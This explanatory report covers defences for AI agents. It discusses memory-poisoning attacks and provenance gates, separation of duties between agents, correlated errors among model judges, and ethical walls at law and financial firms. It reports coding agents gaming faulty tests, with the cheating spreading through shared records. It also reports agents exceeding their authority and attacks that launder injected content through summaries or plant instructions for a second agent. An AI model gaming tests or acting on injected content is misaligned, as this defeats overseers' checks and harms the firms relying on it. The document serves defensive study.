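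MemLineage therefore also records which earlier entries influenced each new one. An attribution program gives each influence a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and a weight above a threshold $\tau$ counts as strong. Every entry has a risk level from 0 for trusted material to 3 for external material. A new entry $c$ takes the highest level among the entries $p$ that strongly influenced it:

$$\text{risk}(c) = \max_{p:\ w(p,c) > \tau} \text{risk}(p)$$

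When the agent requests a sensitive action, a gate checks the entries that the request's details came from. If any of them derives from an external source, the gate can refuse the request or repair it. For instance, if an email supplied the account number and a trusted bill contains a different one, the gate can substitute the number from the bill.

Ouyang and Hou proved that the warning survives any chain of summaries in which every link is strong, so the protection depends on the weights. In one scripted test, the first link had a weight of 0.9 and each later link was 30% weaker. The fifth link then has a weight of

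$$0.9 \times 0.7^4 \approx 0.22$$

With a threshold of 0.3, the fifth summary would no longer inherit the warning. If an entry has no strong link to any earlier one, MemLineage treats it as trusted. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge that an attacker who can lower the weights can exploit this default. A firm can reverse the default, but the gate will then stop more legitimate actions.

In tests on a scripted agent, MemLineage stopped all three kinds of memory attack, while signatures alone stopped one. Another test used six pairs of task and attack from AgentDojo's banking domain. With a setting that made the agent unusually easy to fool, all six attacks succeeded without MemLineage and none succeeded with it. With the normal setting, only one succeeded even without a defence. These tests show that the mechanism works as designed, but they are too small to estimate how often it would fail in practice.

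### Fixing authority when the agent writes the note

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes TMA-NM, a design that doesn't use weights. A monitor outside the model records the origin of each entry when the agent writes it. The monitor identifies the origin by the channel through which the content arrived and ignores any self-description in the text. Entries from the user or a trusted tool can support an action such as a payment. The agent's own conclusions can inform its work, but neither they nor external content can authorise an action.

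Anything derived from external content has the same status as that content, even if the agent rewords it. The note about Harbour Data's bank therefore has no more authority than the email. The email's account number also stays untrusted if the agent passes it to a trusted tool and the tool returns it. The monitor can't track data inside the tool, so it marks the output as untrusted whenever the input is untrusted.

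The agent can still act on information from outside, but only after checks. For example, if the agent tries to pay the new account, the gate finds that the account number came from an untrusted entry. It then looks for two independent trusted sources that confirm the number, such as the firm's supplier register and the bank's confirmation service. Ten more emails with the same number would not count as confirmation. If the gate can't find two such sources, it prompts the user for approval and refuses the payment without it. The approval covers one tool, account and amount, and works once, much like the approval in *Provable Authority*.

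Louck traces the requirement for two sources to Clark and Wilson's separation of duties. The design also makes C5 workable for memory, because the "save note" procedure doesn't have to decide whether a note is true. It can safely store any text as long as it attaches the right origin.

### What the proofs cover

Louck checked the design with a model checker, a program that explores every state a simplified system can reach. The simplified system had three memory slots and at most two sessions. In all 3,270 reachable states, no external entry caused a consequential action without the required confirmation from two trusted sources or the user's approval. The checker found violations when Louck removed the recording of origins, and when gates relied on a note's wording or on a record of its sources that rewording can erase. The attack took three steps: store an untrusted entry, paraphrase it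 and act on it.

The proof for three slots doesn't automatically apply to more, so Louck extended it by showing that each kind of step, such as writing or paraphrasing, preserves the security property from any state that satisfies a set of conditions. The argument has the same structure as Clark and Wilson's induction. The model checker verified that the steps preserve the property in the small system, and Louck argued by hand that the number of slots and sessions makes no difference.

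The negative result is limited because it assumes that an attacker can erase the record of a note's sources but can't alter the record of its origin. Yet TMA-NM also relies on source information, such as the fact that the agent derived a note from an email. When the sources are uncertain, it makes the cautious assumption. MemLineage can be nearly as cautious. In its simplest setting, every entry the agent retrieved counts as a full-strength influence on the next note, so the warning carries over to a paraphrase. MemLineage would also need Louck's rule that a tool's output inherits the status of its input. Louck acknowledges that a lineage system with unerasable origin labels would amount to a version of TMA-NM.

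### Testing on eight models

Louck compared five set-ups on eight commercial and open models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models have since replaced all of them. In the direct attacks, the agent stored untrusted content unchanged. In the disguised attacks, the content reached the memory through a summary, a trusted tool or several planted copies. The table shows the percentage of attacks that caused a harmful action.

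| Defence | Direct attacks | Disguised attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 |
| Judging the content | 0 | 68 |
| Tracing the sources | 0 | 47 |
| Information-flow control that assumes clean memory | 84 | 68 |
| TMA-NM | 0 | 0 |

Every set-up also allowed all the legitimate actions that had two trusted confirmations, so TMA-NM didn't reach a zero attack success rate by blocking everything. There were 192 trials of each type of attack, which puts the true success rate against TMA-NM below about 2% under the test conditions.

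Louck wrote simplified versions of the rival defences, so the comparison needs some care. The information-flow version attaches no labels to anything it loads from memory, so it was bound to do no better than having no defence. We can't infer from its result how FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, would perform if a firm kept its labels with the stored notes. The tracing version treated uncertain sources as trusted, as MemLineage does by default. When Louck reversed that default in a smaller test, disguise by summary stopped working, but 74% of attacks through a trusted tool still succeeded, and the system blocked every legitimate action whose sources were unclear.

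TMA-NM's zero attack success rate in the main test follows almost directly from its design, because it was given correct origin labels. A separate test with Mem0, which rewrites what it stores, is more informative. Attacks succeeded in 50.0% of 96 trials without the defence and in none with it, and each version allowed 95 of 96 legitimate actions. The labels survived because the monitor kept them outside the text that Mem0 rewrote.

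The evidence against judging notes by their content is also fairly strong. A note saying that a supplier has changed banks looks the same whether or not it is true. Louck had a model score each note for signs of malice and tried a range of thresholds. The threshold that let every legitimate action through missed 25.9% of the disguised attacks, and the only one that stopped all of them also blocked every legitimate action.

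### Where the protection stops

All of TMA-NM's guarantees require correct origin labels. If an attacker takes over a trusted tool, the monitor will label its output as trusted. The two-source rule limits the damage when the gate is confirming an untrusted detail. In Louck's test, no attacks succeeded when the attacker controlled one trusted source, but 67% succeeded when the attacker controlled two independent ones.

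The monitor must also identify which stored detail the agent has used. This is easy if the account number in the payment request matches one in a note, but much harder if the agent assembles the number from fragments in several entries. Some of Louck's supporting tests relied on matching text, which an attacker could evade by disguising the number. To fix this, Louck proposes attaching an unforgeable token to each value and carrying it through every step, but TMA-NM doesn't do that yet.

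It is also unclear how often the gate would interrupt people, because Louck didn't measure how often two independent sources exist for routine business. Without two such sources, each action needs the user's confirmation. Wei and Xiong regard frequent approval requests as a security weakness, because people start approving without reading. At the advisory firm, the supplier register and the bank could confirm most account numbers, but there might be no trusted source for the claim that a rival is about to withdraw from an auction.

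TMA-NM excludes memory that several agents share. If the firm's research agent saves a note that its payments agent later loads, the guarantee doesn't cover the transfer unless both agents use the same labels and trust the same monitor.

It also leaves ordinary answers unprotected. An external entry can't trigger a payment, but the agent can still load it and let it influence a report, as long as the software shows where the information came from. This gap is serious for a firm whose main product is advice. If someone plants a false reserve price for the offshore licence on a web page, the agent may store it and later recommend a bid to Ann that is too low. If she passes the recommendation on to Oil Company A, the company could lose the licence even though the agent took no action that the gate controls.

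## Does separation of duties work when the parties are AI agents?

Clark and Wilson relied on separate people to catch an invoice that looks valid but isn't genuine. At the advisory firm, Ed records invoices and Fay approves them. The firm now wants a separate agent to do each job.

### Three ways to separate two steps

Sandhu's *Transaction Control Expressions for Separation of Duties* (1988) attached a history to each document, such as a cheque, and required a different person for each step. Simon and Zurko's *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (1997) described this history-based form alongside static and dynamic ones. The table applies all three forms to Fay.

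| Form | What it forbids | Harbour Data's invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Holding both roles | Fay can approve invoices but can never record one |
| Dynamic | Using both roles in one session | Fay can hold both roles but can't use them in the same login |
| History-based | Carrying out both steps on the same item | If Fay records this invoice, she can approve others but not this one |

The dynamic form is the weakest on its own because it covers only one session at a time. Fay could record the invoice in the morning, log out, and approve it in the afternoon. An agent can start a new session in seconds, so the rule hardly restricts it.

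Static separation suits agents better than it suits a small office, where somebody has to cover for an absent manager. With agents, the firm can cheaply run a second one whose only permission is to approve invoices.

Under the history-based form, the gate allows somebody to approve invoice $i$ only if

$$\text{recorder}(i) \neq \text{approver}(i)$$

As with the Chinese Wall, the firm has to decide what counts as the same party. If the history identifies parties by session, an agent can record the invoice in one session and approve it in the next. If it identifies them by agent, Ed can tell one agent to record a fake invoice and another to approve it. So the gate should also compare the people who gave the agents their tasks.

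*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) applies a history-based rule to the documents that agents read. Agents can use only published versions, and a reviewer may publish other people's drafts but not their own. If an agent drafts a page with new bank details for Harbour Data, somebody else has to approve it before other agents can rely on it. The rule applies only in "governed" mode, which is off by default. When it is off, agents can use every new document as soon as its author creates it.

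ContextNest also identifies parties by name, typically an email address, so two agents with different addresses count as two parties. It does not protect against a reviewer who approves false information.

### What the second person provides

Separation of duties works with Ed and Fay for several reasons. They are different people, so Ed can't act as Fay. They judge independently, so a mistake by Ed doesn't make the same mistake by Fay more likely. Their interests differ, because Fay gains nothing if Ed steals from the firm and may lose her job if she lets it happen. Collusion is also unattractive, because Ed would have to find a willing manager, share the money and risk being reported to the police.

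Two agents can have separate names and permissions and still lack the other conditions that make separation of duties work. If they share a memory, the false note about Harbour Data's bank can mislead both. If they share standing instructions, a line such as "clear all overdue invoices today" pushes both towards approval. Neither has a salary or a reputation to lose. They can also collude without an agreement, because an attacker who controls the first agent's output can put instructions for the second in the invoice's comment field.

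### An experiment with four roles

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested a design that divides an agent's work on a computer into four roles. A planner proposes an action, such as deleting a file. A policy gate allows the action, denies it or asks for approval. An executor performs only what the gate has authorised, and an auditor reviews the log. The gate is fixed code, so it always returns the same decision for the same request under the same policy.

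The 313 test cases covered ordinary work, openly dangerous commands, disguised ones, tampering with approvals, and broken configurations. The main measure was how many of 117 disguised attacks the system permitted.

| Controls | Attacks permitted (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 98.3 |
| Simple gate that checks command text | 43.6 |
| All four roles | 30.8 |
| All four roles and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7 |

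A sandbox limits which files a program can change, regardless of the gate's decision. It stopped three-quarters of the attacks that got past the four roles. The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran attacks against the real one, five of the 66 attacks that could test it (7.6%) took effect, but they weren't the ones the simulation had predicted.

The design refused six of 54 legitimate tasks, or 11.1%. The gate had permitted all six, but the sandbox allowed changes in fewer folders than the gate did.

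Jing also tested how well approvals held up after the gate issued them. Having the executor compare the file it was about to run with the approved version raised the share of tampering attempts blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. When eight processes wrote to the audit log at once, 31.3% of the records were lost, so an auditor could not have checked those actions. Jing stopped the loss by making the processes take turns.

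Jing told three models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, to require approval before any dangerous action, and had them judge 150 cases five times each. They permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. Jing counted a request for approval as permission, assuming the agent would grant its own request, so the figure overstates how many would be permitted if a person answered the requests. The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer all five times in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model.

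The table uses the same assumption about approval requests, so the improvement it shows came from fixed code and the sandbox, not from a second party's judgement. Jing did not study collusion between agents, but cites the security company Kovrr's warning that agents can approve their own requests by routing them through each other. The experiment is good evidence for taking enforcement away from the model, but it doesn't test whether one agent can reliably approve another's work.

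### Two checkers that miss the same invoices

Suppose each of two checkers misses 10% of fake invoices. If their misses are independent, both miss the same invoice $0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$ of the time. If they miss exactly the same invoices, the figure is 10%, and the second check adds nothing. For the cases in between,

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the miss rate of each checker and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent checkers to 1 for identical ones.

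Several studies have measured how strongly language models' errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one dataset of 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Errors overlapped more among models from the same company, and also among accurate models from different companies.

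This affects approval. Kim and colleagues graded one model's answers against another's, so a wrong answer counted as correct if both models gave it. This method overrated models weaker than the one used for grading, especially those related to it.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one statement follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent voters:

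$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

All nine models were wrong on the same 51 questions, when fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. By the same measure, human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes across three sets of questions, so people's errors also overlap, but less than the models' do.

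Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models by asking them which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. When frontier models were paired with smaller open-weight models, the correlation between their errors was only 0.07.

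The next table shows the formula's results for 1,000 fake invoices, using these correlations. Choosing between two responses is a different task from checking invoices, so the results are only illustrative.

| Correlation | Fake invoices that both checkers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 |
| 0.07 (frontier and open-weight models) | 16 |
| 0.39 (Kohli's nine models) | 45 |
| 0.56 (three frontier models) | 60 |
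| 1 (identical errors) | 100 |

The second row is too optimistic because it assumes a 10% miss rate, and the open-weight models were right only 66% of the time. A checker that weak would have a higher miss rate and would probably refuse many genuine invoices.

Small changes to a judge didn't make it independent. In Hossain and colleagues' main dataset, having some judges rate each response before choosing didn't measurably change how much their errors overlapped. Two versions of one model that differed only in their random training seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

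*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) therefore looks for a checking signal that doesn't come from a language model. It also warns that an average measure of independence can miss a check that matters in only a few cases. Comparing an account number with the supplier register is one such check. It gives the same result as the agents on nearly every invoice, but it can stop the one with a changed account.

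### When one agent's work changes the next one's behaviour

Agents that behave well alone can behave differently when they see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with coding agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In team experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' code, usually marked as accepted or rejected.

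When working alone, 7% of agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments, cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model Vaid tested, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record contained an accepted cheat.

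One experiment added a reviewer that ran on the same model as the workers. It approved only one of 172 cheats, so a shared model doesn't always make a check ineffective. The rule was explicit, and the reviewer could see the violation in the code. Correlated errors are a greater danger when the problem is hard to see, as with a convincing invoice from a supplier that doesn't exist.

The rejected cheats still did harm because they stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 workers who then saw one also cheated. The advisory firm should therefore keep rejected invoices out of the notes that its recording agent loads. Vaid didn't test whether removing rejected work stops the spread, but a related result is encouraging. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rate was 39%,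 close to the 32% for agents with no such history.

Vaid's results also suggest that punishment deters only some agents. In one experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the agent responsible. Warnings from honest agents helped more, but only if they came before approval. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't label the cheat, compared with 82% when it showed the cheat as accepted.

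These agents didn't collude in the usual sense, because they never agreed on a plan. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. But if payment agents respond the same way, one mistaken approval could become a precedent for many others.

### Authority that agents can combine

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way for a firm to look for dangerous combinations before it runs any agents. Least privilege limits what each agent may do by itself, while least autonomy also counts what an agent could bring about through other agents.

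The method first arranges the organisation's systems in a tree, with the whole company at the top, then divisions, departments and individual systems. If the lowest branch that two systems share is $D$ levels below the top, the distance between them is

$$d = F \times 2^{-(2D+1)}$$

where $F$ runs from 1 to 2 and rises with the sensitivity of the systems. Systems in different divisions are therefore much further apart than systems in the same department.

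Next, the method links one agent to another if the first can write to something the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. It keeps the link only if their permissions span at least a distance $\theta$, which the company chooses. An agent's effective autonomy is everything it can do, plus everything the agents it can reach through these links can do.

The method then flags three kinds of combination. In the first, an agent can unlock access for another agent and also influence what that agent does. In the second, an agent can influence the agent that decides its access. In the third, a chain of influence connects areas the company meant to keep apart. The invoice case fits the second kind, because the approving agent reads the recording agent's summary before releasing the payment.

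Every approver has to read the request, so this warning could apply to almost any approval process between agents. It is most useful as a reason to restrict what the agents can send each other. A form with a supplier number and an amount gives the recording agent much less room to influence the decision than a paragraph of explanation.

The distance threshold could also make the method miss the invoice problem. In Parisel's worked example, the threshold $\theta$ is about 0.219, the distance between sensitive systems in finance and engineering. Two sensitive finance systems are $1.75 \times 2^{-5} \approx 0.055$ apart. If both invoice agents work entirely within finance, the method discards the link between them, so it never checks the pair. To catch the pair, the firm would have to lower the threshold and review many more links.

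Parisel illustrates the theory with an invented example and doesn't test it on a real organisation. A link shows only that one agent could influence another. The method also doesn't account for the order and timing of actions, so it can't replace the runtime gate that blocks forbidden combinations.

### Is a person a better second check?

Parkinson and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts. The figure comes from *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which introduced a classifier to make most of these decisions instead. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the approval rate at 97%.

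Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. The later post provides stronger evidence from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the tester saw a prompt for a clearly dangerous command in place of the original one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People also became less attentive, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

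Human testers added little as a second check behind the classifier. They caught six of the 116 commands it missed, or about 5%, and 137 of the 937 it blocked, or about 15%. If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. Using both checks would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The comparison needs some caution because Anthropic sells the product and used these results to justify the new default. The testers also worked in a test environment, with none of their own files at risk. Fay is responsible for the firm's money and might look harder. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, which is some evidence that people look harder at certain decisions.

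The classifier is a Claude model that checks a Claude agent. To give it some independence, Anthropic designed it to receive the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. The agent therefore can't persuade it to approve an action, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach it. When Anthropic included the explanations and tool results, the classifier did worse on cases where an agent had exceeded its authority.

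The classifier still missed 17% of 52 real cases of this kind. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic recommends careful human review for high-stakes changes.

### Choosing the second check for an invoice

The first check should be fixed code, because a persuasive email can't change its decision and it doesn't share the models' blind spots. It can reject Harbour Data's invoice if the account differs from the one in the supplier register, if there is no purchase order, or if the recording and the approval trace back to the same person. It can't verify that the purchase order is legitimate or that the supplier delivered anything.

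A second agent on the same model can help with those questions if it has its own evidence. It should fetch the purchase order and the delivery record itself, without loading the recording agent's summary or memory, and it should have no permission to change the invoice. If it only rereads the recording agent's account of the invoice, it adds very little separation, even though the log shows two agents.

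A different model needs the same restrictions, and the firm should measure how many errors it catches that the first model misses. The firm could test both models on 200 fake invoices. If each model misses 20 and their errors are independent, about two invoices would get past both. If 15 get past both, the second model catches only five of the 20 that the first missed.

A human reviewer helps most when the evidence lies outside the firm's records. Fay can ask the analysts whether the market statistics arrived, or call Harbour Data on the number in the supplier register. She can also be held accountable for the decision, which no agent can. The firm should ask her to review only large payments, new suppliers and changed accounts, and show her the original documents instead of an agent's summary. It can also test her by occasionally adding a fake invoice to her queue and recording whether she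 stops it.

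## How do law firms and financial firms wall off their agents?

The advisory firm can decide how to check an invoice, but it has less freedom with its clients' secrets. Professional rules and securities law limit which clients a firm may serve at once and require it to keep some information separate. Most of these rules were written for human staff and don't mention AI agents.

### When may a law firm rely on a screen?

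US states base their conduct rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's Model Rules. Rule 1.6 requires lawyers to keep client information confidential, and Rule 1.8 generally forbids them to use it against the client. Rules 1.7 and 1.9 cover conflicts involving current and former clients. Rule 1.10 extends one lawyer's conflict to the whole firm. The New Hampshire Judicial Branch's *Rule 1.10. Imputation of Conflicts of Interest* bars lawyers in a firm from knowingly representing a client whom any one of them would have to turn away if practising alone, unless the conflict is personal and unlikely to affect the other lawyers' work.

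In Chinese Wall terms, Rule 1.10 treats the whole firm as one subject. Brewer and Nash would let a firm advise both oil companies as long as Ann and Ben each advised only one. If Ann and Ben were lawyers, separating them wouldn't normally allow their firm to represent both companies in bids for the same licence. The firm would need informed consent from both clients, and some conflicts can't be resolved even with consent.

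A screen walls off one lawyer and can cure a narrower kind of conflict. Suppose Gus advised Oil Company A on its bid and then joins a law firm that represents Oil Company B. His knowledge would normally disqualify the new firm. Under the ABA's version of the rule, the firm can continue if it promptly keeps Gus out of the matter, gives him no share of the fee and notifies Oil Company A in writing. Maine adopted this version in 2018, according to the advisory note in *Me. R. Prof. Cond. 1.10*. According to an Illinois opinion listed in the Illinois State Bar Association's *Read Illinois Rule of Professional Conduct 1.10 Imputation of Conflicts of Interest*, a firm can use a screen when a lawyer joins it, but not to insulate existing members from each other's conflicts.

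Vendors don't always observe that limit. In *Agents and Ethical Walls*, a post from the legal AI company Harvey, Pereyra (2026) calls for a wall when, for example, an associate moves from defending a company to a team that is suing it. If both teams belong to the same firm, a wall alone won't usually make that lawful, however well the software enforces it.

The legal idea of a conflict is also narrower than the 1989 model's. Under the ABA's official comment on Rule 1.7, representing competing businesses in unrelated litigation isn't ordinarily a conflict. Lawyers therefore look for conflicts between matters (individual pieces of work for a client) as well as between companies.

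A conflict can arise before a firm accepts anyone as a client. Thompson Hine's *ABA delivers guidance on “reasonable measures”* describes how a firm may be unable to represent either side if opposing parties call different lawyers there and each reveals confidential information. An agent that handles first enquiries could quickly create such a conflict, so it should ask only for names until somebody has checked for conflicts.

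### What have lawyers' regulators written about agents?

In Formal Opinion 512, its 2024 opinion on generative AI, the ABA warns that other lawyers in a firm might receive a client's information through a shared tool and use it to benefit other clients, according to JD Supra's *American Bar Association Issues Formal Opinion on Use of Generative AI Tools*. A lawyer must also get informed consent before entering client information into a tool that learns from its users. 2Civility's *Breaking Down the ABA’s Guidance on Using Generative AI in Legal Practice* notes that standard wording in an engagement letter doesn't count as informed consent.

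The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more specific about agents. It warns that a badly configured agent may disclose confidential information "across different matters". Lawyers must limit what an agent can access, monitor it, and prevent it from sending client information outside the firm without safeguards and human review. The guidance covers confidentiality, competence and supervision, but it has no entry on the conflicts rules and doesn't address what an agent may remember from one matter to the next.

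The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would amend six rules, none of them a conflicts rule. One new comment would define "reveal" to include exposing confidential information to a technological system, if this creates a substantial risk of improper use. Under that wording, a lawyer could breach Rule 1.6 before any person had read the information. The proposal isn't final, and the State Bar's *Public Comment* page lists a comment deadline of January 12, 2027.

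Stephens (2026) objects in *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* that the term "agentic AI" does not appear in the draft rules, although the state's Supreme Court had asked the drafters to consider such tools. Stephens, who works for a legal technology company, argues that checking only an agent's final output can miss errors made along the way, while checking every step removes the benefit of using an agent. This is a real difficulty for legal judgement, but it matters less for a wall, because a policy gate can check every file request without a lawyer's help.

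A new California statute takes effect sooner. From January 2027, it will prohibit lawyers from entering confidential or other non-public information into a generative AI system, according to Carolino (2026) in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use*. Read literally, that summary would stop an agent from opening any client file. The law firm Holland & Knight reads the requirement more narrowly, saying it might rule out some consumer tools.

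The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which the association's delegates approved on October 31, contain one guideline on conflicts of interest, two on confidentiality and one on agents. None is specifically about an agent's memory. The commentary has about one page on conflicts and twelve on supervision. As Captain Compliance's *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* (2026) points out, the document is guidance and doesn't amend New York's conduct rules.

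Florida's bar is considering an advisory opinion that focuses on what agents may do. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) reports that the opinion would keep agents from taking depositions or negotiating claims. The draft also discusses an agent that manages a lawyer's calendar by reading emails and transcribing meetings. Such an agent would see material from all of the lawyer's matters, which makes it a poor fit for a system that keeps matters separate.

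The Model Rules on conflicts still don't mention AI agents. Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework* reports that a New York City Bar committee wants a national framework for AI written into the Model Rules. Until then, firms have to govern software with rules about lawyers and their assistants.

### Inside information at banks and brokers

Financial firms also need walls to prevent insider trading. If Bank A's lending team learns that Oil Company A is about to make a large bid, the bank's traders mustn't use that information to buy or sell the company's shares.

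In the United States, Section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act requires brokers and dealers to maintain and enforce written policies reasonably designed to prevent the misuse of material non-public information. Information is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Congress added this requirement in 1988, a year before Brewer and Nash published their model. The section leaves the design of the wall to the firm and doesn't mention software agents.

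A separate SEC rule, 10b5-1, gives a firm a defence against a charge of insider trading if it can show that the individual who made the investment decision was unaware of the inside information and that the firm had reasonable policies to prevent illegal trading. The UK Market Abuse Regulation has a similar provision. The firm's arrangements must effectively ensure that neither the person who made the decision nor anyone who may have influenced it had the inside information. The firm must also not have encouraged or influenced the person who traded.

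Both defences assume that a person makes the decision, which makes them harder to apply when an agent advises that person. Suppose the bank's agent has read about the bid and recommends Oil Company A's shares to a trader without saying why. The trader doesn't know about the bid, so the bank seems to meet the first condition of the US defence. But it would still have to explain why its policies were reasonable if they let an agent on the trading side read the lending team's files. The UK defence looks harder to use, because the bank could plausibly have influenced the trader through its agent's recommendation. If the agent buys the shares itself, it isn't clear which individual made the decision.

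Regulators have commented on AI but haven't settled these questions. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, warned in its December 2025 oversight report that agents might exceed their authority, misuse sensitive data or make decisions that are hard to trace, but the report created no new legal requirements. In September 2025, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority said it didn't plan extra rules for AI and would rely on its existing ones.

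### Can an agent know a secret?

Lawyers distinguish between information that a firm holds and facts that a person knows. The Model Rules define knowledge as a person's actual knowledge, which a court may infer from the circumstances. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, describes a computer program as an instrument of the people who use it, not as an agent in the legal sense. On that view, a bid in an agent's memory is like a bid in a filing cabinet. The firm holds it, but using the same agent doesn't by itself mean that Ben knows it.

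When the agent gives Ben advice, it is more like a paralegal than a filing cabinet, because it can use one client's bid to improve another's. The ABA's comment on Rule 1.10 says that a paralegal's conflict doesn't automatically disqualify the firm, but the firm must ordinarily screen the paralegal from the matter. If courts treated agents the same way, a firm might keep the client by screening an agent that had learned something it shouldn't have. The Model Rules don't say whether courts should do so, and California's proposed change to Rule 5.3 wouldn't settle the question, because it concerns human assistants who use technology.

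In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whether a seller knew of its buyers' mistake when its trading program sold them cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. The majority looked at the programmer's state of mind, because the program's rules fixed its response to any given input. That approach is little help with a language-model agent that finds Oil Company A's bid by itself, since its programmer may never have heard of the company.

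Pereyra is firmer, writing that if an agent learns a fact in one matter and then works on the other side of a wall, the current ethics rules "unambiguously" treat the new work as contaminated. This is an interpretation, since the rules don't address an agent's context. But the duty of confidentiality supports his practical conclusion. If Oil Company A's bid changes the advice that Oil Company B receives, the firm has used one client's information for the benefit of another, whether or not anyone knew. A firm should therefore assume that a court might treat the lawyers who rely on an agent's work as knowing whatever the agent can draw on.

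### Agents confined to one matter

Legal AI companies increasingly build their products around the matter. Law firms already give each matter a number and use it to file documents and bill hours. Pereyra proposes that every agent, document and conversation belong to one matter, and that an agent be unable to reach anything outside it. If the software can't confirm that a document belongs to the matter, the agent skips it and flags the problem.

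Harvey wants to enforce the walls a law firm already has, rather than decide where they go. Most large law firms use Intapp's software to check for conflicts, and systems such as iManage or NetDocuments to control access to documents. In Pereyra's account, the agent inherits these systems' restrictions, and Harvey's software enforces them whenever the agent retrieves documents, builds a context or produces an answer. According to 商傳媒's *法律AI恐洩漏機密 律所築防火牆防利益衝突踩紅線* (2026), a news report from Taiwan, Harvey released a direct connection to Intapp's walls in July 2026. Legora, a competitor, expanded its own partnership with Intapp in August.

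The walls an agent inherits can have gaps. Intapp's *The three hidden gaps in your ethical walls* describes a firm that blocks a matter in its practice management system but not in its document store. A lawyer might never notice the gap, but an agent that searches both systems at once will find the documents. The Taiwanese report describes a similar gap at firms that rely only on their document system for walls, since an agent may also search Microsoft Teams and SharePoint.

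Timing can leave another gap. A firm may open a matter in several systems before the wall is active in all of them, and Intapp considers a delay of 30 seconds usually low-risk for people. Pereyra estimates that a junior associate reviews 30 to 50 documents a day, which is at most one every ten minutes or so. An agent that reads 300 documents in ten minutes would get through

$$\frac{300}{600\text{ seconds}} \times 30\text{ seconds} = 15\text{ documents}$$

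before the wall closed. The firm can avoid this by keeping agents out of a new matter until every connected system has confirmed the wall.

All of this comes from the vendors, and neither Harvey nor Intapp cites an independent test of its walls. Pereyra's post calls information barriers the most important unsolved problem in legal AI and ends by stating that Harvey enforces them at every layer. Intapp recommends giving a test agent a screened matter and seeing what it can find, and adds that few firms have done so. The test should also include files the agent is allowed to open.

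Intapp also presents the law as more settled than it is. It describes California's comment on Rule 5.1 as "recently amended" and claims that the amendment requires firms to set access controls for each matter. The amendment is only a proposal. The State Bar of California says it would require managers to make reasonable efforts to establish policies on AI use, and does not mention access controls for each matter.

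### Permission lists instead of histories

A product confined to one matter applies a simpler rule than the 1989 model. Let $L(m)$ be the list of people who may work on matter $m$, and $M(o)$ the matter to which document $o$ belongs. When user $u$ starts an agent session in matter $m$, the agent may read $o$ if and only if

$$u \in L(m) \quad \text{and} \quad M(o) = m$$

This decision does not use the access history, $N$. If Ann is on the lists for both oil companies, she can open one matter in the morning and the other in the afternoon, and both sessions will comply with the rule. The product prevents the agent from combining the two matters, but it relies on the lists to prevent Ann from doing so.

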